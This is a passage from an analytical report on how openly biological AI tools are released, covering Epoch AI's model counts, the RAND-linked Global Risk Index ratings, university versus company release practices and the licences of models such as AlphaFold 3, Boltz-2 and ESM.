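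An invented example shows how both figures could come from the same field. Suppose there are 1,000 tools, and 400 of them have public code and weights. Only 230 of those 400 have papers that say so explicitly, so a survey based on papers would count 23% of the tools as open. A maintainer then builds an index that includes 200 of the 400 open tools but only 80 of the 600 others, which makes an open tool about four times as likely to be included. Of the 280 tools in the index, 71% are open. The true share is 40%, even though the survey and the index each followed their own rules correctly.

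Stricter selection would have a stronger effect. Alkaeed and colleagues required available weights for inclusion in their survey of healthcare models, with a few exceptions, so nearly every model in it has some weights available. The survey is useful to a hospital choosing a model, but it can't be used to estimate how often developers of healthcare AI release weights. The 71% figure has a milder form of the same problem, which makes it a poor estimate for the whole field. It is a reasonable estimate of how many of the tools that biologists are likely to hear about are open.

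### The base models behind other models

All these percentages count every model equally, although some releases matter far more than others. In the 2026 count, 253 of the 1,196 models (21%) are fine-tuned versions of an existing base model. Epoch AI found that 58 of these started from ESM-2, a model trained on millions of protein sequences. The next most common bases were ProtBERT (15), AlphaFold 2 (7) and ProtGPT2 (7).

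ESM-2's weights capture general patterns in protein sequences, so a group that wants to predict binding sites, for example, can continue training on a smaller set of proteins whose binding sites are known. If nobody had released those weights, the groups behind the 58 models would have had to find another base model or train their own.

The four most common base models account for only 87 of the 253 fine-tuned models, or about a third. The figure of 58 probably understates how much people rely on ESM-2, because a group can also leave ESM-2 unchanged and feed its output into a small new model. Such a model does not meet Epoch AI's definition of fine-tuning, which requires further training of the base model's weights. The database has a separate field for models that use other models, but it applies only to AI agents.

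This reuse makes withheld weights less of an obstacle than they appear. If a group fine-tunes ESM-2 and keeps its weights private, but publishes its training code and training examples, another group can download ESM-2 and repeat the work cheaply. A competent lab could therefore easily reproduce some of the models without public weights. It is unclear how many, because Eaves and colleagues found that papers often lacked the details needed for retraining.

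All four of these base models came out before September 2024, the start of the period covered by the 2026 count. Its percentages for new releases therefore provide little information about the older tools that people already have and still build on.

### Is the field becoming more open?

No survey shows whether open release has become more or less common. Epoch AI's documentation for its 2025 database lists 24% for access to weights and 17% for training code, but these are the shares of models for which staff had filled in each field, whatever they had entered. Comparing them with the 2026 figures of 23% and 28% therefore does not show that the release of weights has held steady while the release of training code has risen.

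Filling in the blanks would not make the two databases comparable, because the 2025 one consists mostly of prominent models that staff chose by hand. Epoch AI still maintains it separately, and by May 2026 it had grown to only 383 models. When Villalobos and Atanasov announced it, they reported trends in computing and training dataset size, not openness. The Global Risk Index reports no trend in openness either, and its often-quoted figure of 61.5% fully open applies only to the few tools it rated most concerning.

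Studies of neighbouring fields don't fill the gap. *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research* examined 453 papers published between 2016 and 2021 and found that almost exactly half had not shared the code behind their results. Epoch AI's 58% for inference code is higher, but most of those earlier papers used code to analyse biomedical data rather than to present an AI model. *Computational approaches for drug–drug interaction prediction*, a review of models that predict when medicines will interfere with each other, describes the release of code and models as "improving but still uneven". It found about 50 papers that provided at least some code or model files, but gives no yearly figures to show an improvement.

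The 2026 database has a release date for every model, so it could support a modest test comparing the share of papers announcing public weights in late 2024 with the share a year later, using the same method for both. The database covers at most about a year and a half, because Epoch AI's *Publications* page dates the report to 20 February 2026, although Manlangit and colleagues cite it with an April date. The test would also show only whether researchers had become more likely to mention their weights. Finding out whether they had become more likely to share them would require checking the repositories for each year's models at the same interval after publication, because older projects have had more time to add missing files and for their links to break.

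## Are the tools of greatest misuse concern as open as the rest?

The tools of greatest misuse concern seem to be about as open as other advanced tools, but the evidence is thin. Nearly all of it comes from the Global Risk Index, which directly compared tools' capability with their accessibility and found no correlation. Its usually quoted finding, that 61.5% of the most concerning tools were fully open, is less informative because there is no equivalent figure for the less concerning tools and because a tool's availability counted towards its rating.

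### How the team rated the tools

The index's team made two assessments of each of its 57 finalists. According to Zakaria, one covered "misuse-relevant capabilities", meaning things the tool can do that might help someone cause harm, and the other covered "maturity and availability". Zakaria doesn't define these terms, but presumably maturity means how well developed and dependable a tool is, and availability means how easily an outsider can get it. The team then combined the assessments into a composite score and sorted the tools into three ratings.

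| Rating | Meaning | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Action to be considered | 15 | 26% |
| Green | No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

RAND describes the Red tools as high concern and says the Amber ones warrant case-by-case follow-up. A Green tool isn't necessarily safe. Depending on how the team combined the scores, it might have no worrying abilities, or it might have some but be immature or hard to get.

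Zakaria's presentation gives neither the formula nor the weights, and both can change how tools rank. Suppose assessors score capability and availability from 1 to 5. A very capable tool that almost nobody can get scores 5 and 1, while a middling tool with middling availability scores 3 and 3. Adding the scores gives both tools 6, but multiplying them gives the first tool 5 and the second 9. Assessors could also set a minimum capability score and consider availability only for tools that reach it.

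The ratings also leave out much of what determines actual danger. Chan and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the user's knowledge, intent and laboratory access, and on the safeguards in place. They consider it an open question whether an openly released model gives a malicious user anything that published sequences and search tools don't already. Zakaria lists threat modelling and cost–benefit analysis among the improvements for future assessments. A Red tool could be extremely valuable to vaccine researchers, and its rating would not reflect that.

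### Eight tools out of thirteen

The 61.5% figure represents 8 of the 13 Red tools. Chan and colleagues call these tools "fully open-source", and Zakaria calls them "open source", but neither lists the parts a developer had to release to qualify. Chan and colleagues also report that 82.5% of the finalists, or 47 of the 57, had at least one open-source component. This suggests the team recorded the parts of each tool separately and counted a tool as fully open only if every part was public. It is unclear whether those parts included the training data, which would be a much stricter requirement than releasing only code and weights.

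The 61.5% figure is for Red tools that are fully open, while the 82.5% figure is for tools that are at least partly open, so comparing the two doesn't show whether Red tools are less open than the rest. That would require the share of Amber and Green tools that are fully open, which neither Chan and colleagues nor Zakaria reports.

The published totals show only that between 0% and 89% of the Amber and Green tools are fully open. Of the 47 tools with an open component, at least 8 are Red, so at most 39 of the 44 Amber and Green tools have one, and anywhere from none to all of those 39 could be fully open. The Red tools could therefore be far more open than the others or considerably less open.

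As a description of the 13 Red tools, the 61.5% has no sampling error, because the team looked at all of them. The small number becomes a problem when people use the figure to describe high-concern tools in general. To see how much of a problem, we can treat the 13 as a random sample from a larger population in which an unknown share *p* is fully open. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, contains every value of *p* that satisfies

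|8/13 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/13)

The 95% interval contains every value of the true share, *p*, that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. Solving for *p* gives a range of about 36% to 82%.

Even that wide range is probably too narrow, because the 13 tools are not a random sample. The team chose the finalists partly for their variety. Some of the Red tools may also come from the same research group, and if that group releases all its work in the same way, the sample contains fewer than 13 independent decisions. A mistake about one tool's release would move the figure by almost eight percentage points.

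The whole interval is above 23%, the share of models with public weights in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. This does not show that dangerous tools are unusually open. Epoch AI's figure is probably too low, and its database includes hundreds of obscure models, whereas the index's finalists are state-of-the-art tools. Well-known tools are more likely to be available whether or not they are dangerous.

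Knowing how many of the other 44 finalists are fully open would allow a fairer comparison, but still a weak one. Fisher's exact test, which is used to compare shares in small groups, would find a significant difference at the usual 5% level only if at most 12 of the 44 (27%) or at least 39 (89%) were fully open. Any number in between would be compatible with no real difference.

### When openness raises the score

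The larger problem is circularity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the top-rated tools as having high misuse potential "due to dangerous capabilities and accessibility" and says that 61.5% of them were fully open source. If accessibility raises a tool's score, the highest-scoring tools will tend to be easy to get, even if developers ignore danger when deciding what to release.

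In a hypothetical set of 100 tools, 40% of the tools at each capability level are fully open. Each tool gets 3 points for high capability, 2 for medium or 1 for low, plus 1 if it is fully open. Any tool with at least 3 points is Red.

| Capability | Tools | Fully open | Restricted | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 6 | 9 | All 15 |
| Medium | 20 | 8 | 12 | The 8 open ones |
| Low | 65 | 26 | 39 | None |
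| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 | 23 |

Of the 23 Red tools, 14 (61%) are fully open, compared with 26 (34%) of the other 77. The scoring rule created this entire difference, so it is not evidence that developers were careless with their most dangerous tools.

This imaginary field has almost the same headline figures as the index, with 23% of tools rated Red and about 61% of the Red tools open. The index's figure may still have arisen differently, since the team may have given availability much less weight. Full openness wasn't required for a Red rating, because five of the 13 Red tools weren't fully open. A tool can also be highly available without being open, for example through a free website that anyone can use, so the circularity is weaker if the team gave such tools high marks for availability too.

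Maturity could strengthen the effect. When a developer publishes a tool's code, other researchers can find its bugs, improve its documentation and show that it works on new problems. Open tools may therefore mature faster than closed ones, which would raise their scores even if the team ignored availability.

A rating that includes availability is a poor basis for measuring how available dangerous tools are. Including it still makes sense for choosing which tools to assess in more depth, since a dangerous tool that anyone can download is more urgent than an equally dangerous one kept on a company's servers.

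### Comparing capability with access

The solution is to sort the tools by capability score alone and then compare how openly developers released the more and less capable ones. In the imaginary field above, this gives the correct figure of 40% at every capability level.

The team seems to have checked whether the tools of greatest concern are as open as the rest. Chan and colleagues report that it found "no correlation between misuse-relevant capabilities and tool accessibility". If so, developers of advanced tools were neither systematically holding back the more worrying ones nor releasing them more freely. This is the most direct evidence available on the question.

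This is still fairly weak evidence. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and with 57 tools, a standard test can't distinguish a correlation from zero unless it is at least about 0.26 in either direction. A correlation of that size could be important. If half of all tools were open, for example, it could mean that 37% of the more capable half were open, compared with 63% of the less capable half. Chan and colleagues don't give the size of the correlation, so the study could have missed a moderate tendency for developers to be more careful with riskier tools.

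The choice of finalists also limits the result. All 57 came from a shortlist of tools that might have frontier capabilities, so the comparison includes only advanced tools. Capability might be unrelated to openness among the finalists and still be related to it across the whole field, most of which the team never scored.

Differences between types of tool could also hide a pattern. According to Manlangit and colleagues, protein engineering had more tools requiring action than any other category in the index. If protein designers usually share their code and researchers in some other category usually don't, a comparison across all 57 tools would mix up each field's habits with developers' response to risk. Comparing tools within each category would avoid this, but the eight categories average only about seven finalists each.

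Epoch AI's 2026 database is large enough for a rougher comparison by category. Epoch AI considers models that predict pathogen properties particularly relevant to biosecurity, and anyone could compare their access tags with those of the other models. Release played no part in assigning the categories, so the comparison would not be circular. But a category is a crude substitute for a capability score, since two models with the same purpose can differ enormously in how well they work.

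New tools can also look less open than they eventually become, because developers sometimes release code and weights months after the paper. Zakaria says that most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. If the most capable tools were also the newest, the study would have underestimated how open they are now.

### Judgement in place of tests

All of these comparisons depend on the capability scores, which probably rest more on expert judgement than on tests. Before the index appeared, *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, set out the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's preference for this approach. The paper distinguishes evaluations, which test a model's performance directly, from risk assessments, which draw on published research and consultation with experts, and describes risk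 assessments as an effective and feasible alternative. Two of its four authors, Richard Moulange and Cassidy Nelson, are also among the six people credited with the index in *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when language models should refuse biological requests.

Their preference is understandable because the tools are hard to test. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* calls the inability to benchmark such varied tools reliably a major obstacle for both developers and security specialists. Laboratory tests take a lot of resources, and many groups have no access to them. Even good tests of individual tools would not produce a common scale. An assessor can measure how often a structure predictor is right and how many of an enzyme-design tool's proposals work, but has no obvious way to decide which result is more worrying.

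Relying on published research could also make capability scores depend on openness. Once outsiders can download a tool, they write papers about what it can do, so assessors have more evidence about open tools than closed ones. Assessors might give a closed tool a low score because nobody has demonstrated a worrying ability, or a high one as a precaution. Either choice would distort the correlation between capability and access, and it is hard to say which is more likely.

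The team could reduce this problem by having different people score capability and availability, and by removing release details from the material the capability assessors read. Having two people score each tool independently and publishing how often they agreed would also help. Zakaria's presentation does not include an agreement rate.

Small disagreements over whether a tool is Red or Amber would change the headline result. If the assessors had moved two of the fully open Red tools down to Amber, 6 of 11 Red tools (55%) would have been fully open. If they had instead moved two fully open tools up from Amber, assuming there were two, the share would have been 10 of 15 (67%).

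The ratings are still useful, because experts can often tell that a tool deserves a closer look without being able to measure exactly what it can do. Zakaria recommends urgently testing the priority tools in greater depth. Those tests could move some tools out of the Red group and perhaps bring others in, which would change the 61.5% figure.

### What the missing names prevent

Without the finalists' names, nobody outside the project can repeat the scoring or check whether the eight fully open tools are complete. They may not be, since the audit by Eaves and colleagues found faults even in releases that seemed complete.

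Still, the case for secrecy is strong, especially for the fully open Red tools, which developers can no longer withdraw. Manlangit and colleagues took a similar precaution in their much smaller project. They discussed tools only by category when assessing risk. They published their code but withheld the data files that linked particular tools to risks.

The team could publish the most useful comparison without naming any tools, using only a small table of how many tools of low, medium and high capability were fully open, partly open or closed. Releasing a separate row for each tool would be riskier, even without names. The 57 finalists come from 24 countries, so some countries probably have only one or two, and a row that gave the country, category and year of release might be enough to identify a tool.

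Independent reviewers could check the scores under a confidentiality agreement. They would rate the same 57 tools without seeing the original ratings, then publish only how often their ratings matched the originals and whether the correlation between capability and access was still close to zero.

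## Do universities release more openly than companies?

Nobody seems to have published figures comparing how universities and companies release biological AI tools. In individual cases, companies' practices range from publishing a model with its training data to letting no outsider use it. The clearest difference is probably that companies keep some models entirely to themselves, and surveys based on papers miss those.

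### Who builds the tools

Universities produced the vast majority of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 database, followed by research institutes and then companies. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from the Stanford AI research institute HAI, similarly reports that most scientific models come from academic and government institutions, while companies dominate general-purpose AI.

Epoch AI could link only 865 of the 1,196 models in its database to an organisation, but universities would probably still have the largest share if it had linked the rest. If universities built at least 70% of the 865, they built just over half of all the models, even if they built none of the other 331. The companies' share is much less certain. If companies built 10% of the 865, for example, their share of the whole database could be anywhere from 7% to 35%.

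Companies are far more prominent among the 72 notable models. This may be partly because the most influential models tend to come from industry, as Epoch AI suggests, but it is also because of how the staff chose the 72. The database has about 22 frontier LLMs, mostly from companies. If all 22 are among the notable models, as seems likely, they make up about 31% of them. If, for example, companies built 40 of the 72 (56%), including all the frontier LLMs, then excluding those LLMs would leave companies with 18 of the remaining 50 (36%).

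A model could also qualify as notable because of who made it. Epoch AI's instructions to Gemini, the language model that read the papers, list the developers that count. They include eight companies (such as OpenAI, Apple and the protein design firm Profluent), four non-profit institutes and seven universities. All of them are American or British, so a Chinese developer's model would generally have had to qualify another way, such as through citations.

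The notable models are a poor sample for comparing openness. A model could qualify by having more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, which requires a public page there. A little-known university group could therefore qualify by sharing something popular, while a famous company could qualify just because it was well known, even if it had shared nothing.

### The missing comparison

To compare universities with companies, we need to know how many of their tools each released openly. Zakaria's presentation of the Global Risk Index breaks the tools down by category, date and country, but not by type of developer. RAND says its planned observatory will identify sectors that need closer scrutiny, so it may provide such a breakdown. The online index *Biological Foundation Models* has no field for developers. The repository by Shiying. H and ptnhean records organisation and access, but for only 10 to 20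 tools.

The 2025 Epoch count comes closest to answering this question. Epoch AI has separate labels for academic, industrial and non-profit developers, and for joint projects that lean towards industry or academia. But by June 2025 its staff had recorded whether the weights were available for only 87 models. A comparison could cover at most that many, and as few as 74 if all 13 models without a developer label were among them. The staff may also have recorded this more often for open models, since it is easier to confirm that a download exists than that it doesn't.

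The overall totals don't show whether universities release more openly than companies. The table below shows three versions of an invented field of 1,000 tools. In each, universities built 800 tools and companies built 200, and 230 of the 1,000 have public weights.

| Version | University tools with public weights | Company tools with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Universities much more open | 224 of 800 (28%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
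| No difference | 184 of 800 (23%) | 46 of 200 (23%) |
| Companies much more open | 120 of 800 (15%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |

At most 29% of the university-built tools in this field have released weights, even if no company has released any. The share for company-built tools could be anywhere from zero to 100%. When universities build most of the tools, an overall figure for openness mainly describes universities.

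The same reasoning applies to Epoch AI's actual figure of 23% for public weights. Since universities built most of the models, most university papers can't have announced public weights, though many of the groups may have posted them without saying so in the paper. It is therefore wrong to assume that academic tools are open by default.

### How to compare them

Anyone could use Epoch AI's 2026 database, which records both access and organisations, to make a rough comparison between universities and companies. They would have to sort the organisations into types themselves, because the database doesn't. Searching for "university" would miss some university labs, because Epoch AI told Gemini to prefer the names of specific labs, such as "Baker Lab", to the names of their universities. The comparison should also leave out the frontier LLMs, which would make companies look less open.

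Joint projects are harder to classify. Companies took part in four of the seven biological foundation models from 2025 that Stanford HAI selected, but only one, Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, came from a company alone. The genome model Evo 2 came from the non-profit Arc Institute, the chipmaker Nvidia, Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, so it could reasonably count as a non-profit, company or university model.

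The result can depend on whether the analyst counts joint university-company projects as company projects. Suppose companies on their own published 100 models, 20 with public weights, and joint teams published another 100, 60 with public weights. The companies' rate would be 20% without the joint projects and 40% with them.

Under the 2025 database's 30% threshold for joint projects, a paper with eight university authors and two company authors would presumably count as academic. The 2026 database doesn't record how many authors each organisation had, so an analyst would have to go back to the papers to apply this rule to it. Reporting joint projects as a third group would be simpler and more informative.

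Gemini's tags could also bias the comparison. A company that releases weights probably mentions them in its paper to attract users, whereas a graduate student may not. If so, the database misses more of the universities' public weights than the companies'. To test this, the analyst could check the repositories of 100 randomly chosen models from each group. With samples of that size, a difference of about 14 percentage points would be statistically significant.

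The analyst should also compare tools of the same kind. If companies mostly design drugs, and drug designers share less wherever they work, companies will look secretive because of the field they work in. Counting papers instead of models would also help, since one paper can add several entries.

### Models that companies never publish

Even a careful comparison would cover only models that developers have described publicly. Epoch AI says it has limited insight into the models that biotech and drug companies build in-house. University researchers build their careers on publications, so they have good reason to describe any model that works, while a drug company can use a model for years without disclosing it.

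In the version of the invented field where the two groups don't differ, 23% of each group's tools have public weights. Now suppose companies also built 300 tools they never mentioned publicly. Their true rate would then be 46 of 500, or 9%. A survey of published tools would correctly find that companies' published tools are as open as universities', but it would miss that companies withhold much more of what they build.

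The 23% rate covers only tools that companies decided to publish, so it is useful to a journal or funder considering rules for publication. The 9% rate is the share of everything companies build that is available to outsiders. Nobody can calculate the real value of this second rate, because the number of unpublished tools is unknown.

In *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran (2026) points out that keeping tools private has mixed effects on biosecurity. It may prevent some misuse, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know what the most advanced models can do.

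### Open and closed tools by name

Teran gives three examples of open biological AI: Boltz-2 and the OpenFold preview models, which predict the structures of molecules, and RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins. Teran contrasts them with the work of two companies, Nabla and Isomorphic Labs, which don't give outsiders access to their latest models. Companies helped to build two of the three open examples, so the contrast is not simply between universities and companies.

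| Tool | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion3 | University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design | Open-source software |
| Boltz-2 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Recursion, a drug discovery company | Free download |
| OpenFold previews | Consortium of companies and academic groups | Public models and training data |
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute, Nvidia and two universities | "Fully open", according to Stanford HAI |
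| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale, a company | API, plus a smaller version with open weights |
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | Public code, gated weights |
| Drug Design Engine | Isomorphic Labs | No outside access |
| Latest Nabla models | Nabla | No outside access |

RFdiffusion3 is the only one of Teran's open examples that clearly came from a university alone. It was released in December 2025, combines abilities that previously required several specialised models, and is about ten times faster than its predecessor.

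Companies had an even larger role in OpenFold. According to BiopharmaTrend's *7 companies building foundation models in biology and chemical synthesis*, Cyrus Biotechnology co-founded the consortium in 2022 with Amazon, Nvidia, the drug company Genentech, two other firms and academic partners. They wanted an open model of proteins that anyone could train further. Teran says the consortium released all of its training data, which is unusual. That presumably doesn't include the private data that five drug companies used to train a version of OpenFold3. Companies have therefore helped to build an open model and then improved it in private.

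Some companies have released important models without a university partner, including Meta's ESM-2 and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. About a quarter of the fine-tuned models in the 2026 Epoch count are based on one of these two, and universities presumably built many of them.

A company can also change its approach from one model to the next. Isomorphic Labs helped develop AlphaFold 3, whose weights academics can request. It later announced its Drug Design Engine, which it says performs substantially better because of data and methods that it has not made public.

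These examples show what universities and companies sometimes do, but not how often. Teran chose well-known tools to illustrate a trend. A university group that never shared its weights is unlikely to appear in such a list, because few people would have heard of its model.

### When the developer changes

Boltz began as an academic project and became a company. Tech.eu's *London-based Boltz raises $110M Series A* (2026) describes it as an MIT spin-out that has moved to London. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026), people downloaded its open models more than five million times, and about 100,000 scientists used them. In 2026 the company began charging by usage for newer, proprietary models. By November, six of the world's 20 largest drug companies were paying customers.

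Boltz-2 is a joint academic and company model that anyone could download, while the newer models are closed company products. A survey that included only Boltz-2 would make joint projects look more open, and one that included only the newer models would make companies look more closed. The company's founders had developed the open models at MIT, so comparing Boltz-2 with the newer models shows how one group's choices changed after it started a business. This may be more informative than comparing the company with an unrelated university lab.

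Former Meta researchers founded EvolutionaryScale, which offered the full ESM3 protein model only through an API. Biohub, a research organisation funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, later acquired the company. In May 2026, Biohub (2026) announced the open models ESMC and ESMFold2 and said it was making them available to researchers everywhere. A survey might count ESM models released after the acquisition as the work of a non-profit, even if some of the same people had built them.

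University labs may also depend on companies without becoming part of one. *UW protein institute led by Nobel winner unveils its first AI model* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Institute for Protein Design released its first model developed jointly with Nvidia. On the same day, UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced an open-source model that appears to be the same one. The release followed a grant of computing from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The institute's director, David Baker, called the grant "transformational". It would be misleading to treat such a model as independent of industry, even if university researchers had written the whole paper.

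### Selling designs instead of models

Some companies let customers use a model without giving them the weights. One of Teran's interviewees said a growing number of companies offer biological design services through websites or APIs. A customer describes the molecule they need, and the company's model generates designs. Teran places these services between open and closed release because they give fairly broad access to what a model can do while keeping its weights and data private.

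Surveys of papers probably miss many of these services. A company can sell designs without publishing a paper about its model, and Epoch AI's search would then be unlikely to find the model. The roughly 45 API-only models in Epoch AI's database are therefore weak evidence about the size of the market.

Some commercial arrangements don't fit the surveys' categories. Nexithon Technologies describes a large drug company that signed a contract to run Boltz's newer models inside its own computing environment. Other people can't download the models, so they aren't open, but the drug company doesn't use them through a Boltz API either. Epoch AI has no tag for this kind of private installation.

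OpenAI controls access more tightly with GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology and drug discovery released in April 2026, which customers can use only by joining its trusted access programme. Early partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the non-profit research organisation the Allen Institute. Users can connect the model to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, so a researcher might use a company's closed model to operate a university's open one. The access tag of either model alone would not describe what that researcher can do.

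### Why developers choose differently

Some university groups may release their models openly because they lack the money to control access, as well as because they believe in sharing. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Engineering Biology Research Consortium, 2025) argues that managed access would be prohibitively expensive for the academic groups that commonly build these tools, and would create obstacles for other developers who wanted to improve the tools or build on them. A group that can't afford to check its users has to choose between releasing the weights to everyone and releasing them to nobody.

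How openly companies release their models depends partly on what they sell. A company that uses its model to find drugs would help its competitors by publishing it. Nvidia sells processors for training and running models, so it may benefit when many groups have a good model. The companies in the OpenFold consortium can share the cost of a basic tool and still compete over the drugs they develop with it.

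Boltz seems to have found customers through its free models. According to Nexithon Technologies, Pfizer, GSK, Takeda and Bristol Myers Squibb had discovered the models before the company approached any of those firms. Paid use grew fiftyfold between June and November 2026. That growth is weak evidence of profit, because the company doesn't disclose its revenue and any new service starts from a low level. Still, investors put $110 million into Boltz, which became known by giving its models away.

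Private data could make such companies less open over time. Boltz has agreed to train models on Pfizer's proprietary data, and Pfizer has reason to keep the results from its competitors. Teran thinks that if progress increasingly depends on private datasets, the most advanced abilities could become concentrated in a few wealthy companies. The gap between universities and companies could then widen even if universities kept releasing their models as they do now.

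Publication in a journal and public funding don't guarantee openness either. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code. A November 2025 White House order meant to advance American work on AI and biology requires "uniform and stringent" controls on data access for collaborators outside the federal government. Teran takes this as a sign that some government-sponsored models may also stay closed.

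## What do the licences permit?

Biological AI tools that people can download often have licences that restrict their use. The developers of Boltz-2 released its code and weights in 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use, but EvolutionaryScale's 2024 licence for the small version of ESM3 forbade it. A survey that recorded only whether people can download the weights would count both models as open. None of the main surveys reports how many tools have each kind of licence.

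### From permissive licences to no licence

Whoever writes a program normally holds the copyright in it, and other people need permission to copy or adapt it. A licence gives that permission in advance, on stated conditions.

The BSD and Apache licences are permissive, like the MIT licence. Under all three, a company can sell the software and keep its own changes secret, as long as it passes on the original notice. The differences are small. The Apache licence also covers patents that contributors hold on their contributions, and the usual BSD licence stops people from using the developers' names to promote their own products.

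Some developers release model weights and data under Creative Commons licences. CC BY is permissive but requires credit. Adding NC forbids commercial use, and adding SA ("share alike") requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence. A fine-tuned version of a CC BY-NC-SA model would therefore be non-commercial too.

Non-commercial terms can be hard to apply because companies pay for some university research. Google DeepMind's terms for the AlphaFold 3 weights prohibit research on behalf of a commercial organisation. A university group can use the weights for its own project, but not for one a drug company has hired it to do. It is less clear whether the group can use them for research funded by an unrestricted grant from the same company.

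Some developers write their own terms. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* cover a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. People may use, modify and distribute the model's weights subject to a list of restrictions, and the company can revoke its permission. According to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, an online catalogue of licence texts, the terms also apply to the model's predictions and to any new model trained to imitate AlphaGenome.

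Such terms matter because many models are fine-tuned versions of older ones. Meta released ESM-2 under the MIT licence, so the developers of its 58 descendants in Epoch's 2026 count could choose their own terms. Meta could have set conditions for all 58 if it had used a licence like AlphaGenome's.

Other groups post their code without a licence. Legally, this gives users almost no rights, though people often take it as permission to do anything. GitHub's rules let other users view public code and copy it within the site, but little else. A graduate student will probably run the code anyway without anyone objecting, while a company's lawyers are more likely to tell staff not to use it until the developers give permission.

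### AlphaFold 3 under two sets of terms

Developers can license code and weights separately, and can later change either licence. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code in November 2024, it allowed only non-commercial use. It now distributes the code under the Apache licence, which permits commercial use, but the weights remain gated and non-commercial. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), the restriction also covers the model's output, and the organisations that qualify include universities, news organisations and government bodies.

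The Apache licence lets a company run AlphaFold 3's code, but this is of limited use because the company is not allowed to have the weights that the code needs. Google has published only the inference code, so the company would have to write its own training code and train its own weights, or use another model such as Boltz-2. The databases that AlphaFold 3 searches are less of an obstacle. Of the eight that Google lists, four are free of copyright restrictions and three require only credit.

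The table compares the terms of five releases. For Boltz-2 and Evo 2, it gives the licence that the developers chose at release.

| Release | Licence | Commercial use | Passing on copies | Clause against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-2, code and weights | MIT | Yes | Yes, with the notice | None |
| Evo 2, code and weights | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes, with the notice | None |
| AlphaFold 2, weights | CC BY 4.0 | Yes | Yes, with credit | None |
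| AlphaFold 3, code | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes, with the notice | None |
| AlphaFold 3, weights | Google's own terms | No | Only inside the recipient's organisation | Bars unlawful uses and those on a separate list |

Google DeepMind went from weights that any company could use to weights that no company can use in a single generation of the model.

Institutions can make custom terms even more burdensome. The University of Hong Kong tells each of its AlphaFold 3 users to comply with the terms by requesting and downloading a personal copy of the weights. This seems stricter than Google's rule, which allows sharing inside an organisation.

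Even a developer's own pages can give different licences for the same code. Google DeepMind's form for requesting the weights still describes the code as CC BY-NC-SA, which bars commercial use. The repository is the better guide because people get the code there, but a company that read only the form would think it couldn't use the code.

### Which surveys record licences?

The 2025 Epoch count comes closest to showing what the licences permit, because it separates unrestricted weights from restricted ones. But Epoch AI left that field blank for most models and didn't record the licence itself. Its "restricted use" label could also refer to a ban on weapons research or to a ban on training a competing model, and only the first concerns biosecurity.

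The 2026 count doesn't record licences. Epoch AI told Gemini to tag training code as "Open source" if the developers had released it under an open licence "or as a public repo/package", so code with no licence could get the same tag as code under the MIT licence. Nobody knows how often this happened. If the code for one in five of the roughly 335 models with public training code had no licence, the share of counted models whose training code others may legally reuse would be 22% instead of 28%.

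The Global Risk Index team scored each tool's availability, but Zakaria mentions no assessment of licences. Some of the eight "fully open" Red tools could have licences that bar commercial use, and outsiders can't look up the licences of tools whose names they don't know. RAND says its planned observatory will assess accessibility but doesn't mention licences either.

The smaller lists also lack licence information, except for the audit by Eaves and colleagues, which did check for a licence. The repository by Shiying. H and ptnhean has no field for licences, and *Biological Foundation Models* leaves readers to check them, so some of the tools that the index lists as open may have licences that bar companies from using them.

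Adding code licences to a survey should take little work, because GitHub recognises the standard ones automatically. Licences for weights would take more, because someone has to read the custom terms and record the date, since terms change.

### The OMICtools figure

*A data-supported history of bioinformatics tools* (Levin, Dynomant and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to a large count of licences, but it predates almost all of these models. It analysed OMICtools, a catalogue of software and databases for molecular biology. Of the 7,838 tools with a known licence, 270 (3.4%) had a commercial one. The paper describes the other 7,568 as open source.

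The 96.6% of tools counted as open-source may well include some that were free for academics but closed to companies. Levin and colleagues sorted every tool with a known licence into one of two groups, open-source or commercial. A "commercial licence" usually means that the user has to pay, but a company today needs to know whether a free tool allows commercial use.

The catalogue also had no licence information for about two thirds of its 23,201 tools. The share of commercial tools could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the tools without licence information were commercial, to 67%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but tools with a clearly stated licence may differ from the rest.

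Even a perfect count would be a poor guide to current models. The tools date from 1990 to 2017, and some are databases. Much of the software was conventional, such as programs for comparing DNA sequences, and had no weights that a developer could license separately from the code. More than 69% of the software tools were desktop applications only, so users needed a copy rather than access through a service such as an API. Two American public agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, had funded nearly half of the published tools for which Levin and colleagues had funding information. Still, the count suggests that sharing code was already normal in bioinformatics before developers had large sets of weights to share or withhold.

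### Can a licence restrain misuse?

A licence gives a developer grounds to sue someone who breaks its terms. To do so, the developer must find out about the breach, identify the person responsible, bring the case in a court with jurisdiction over that person, and show that the terms bind them.

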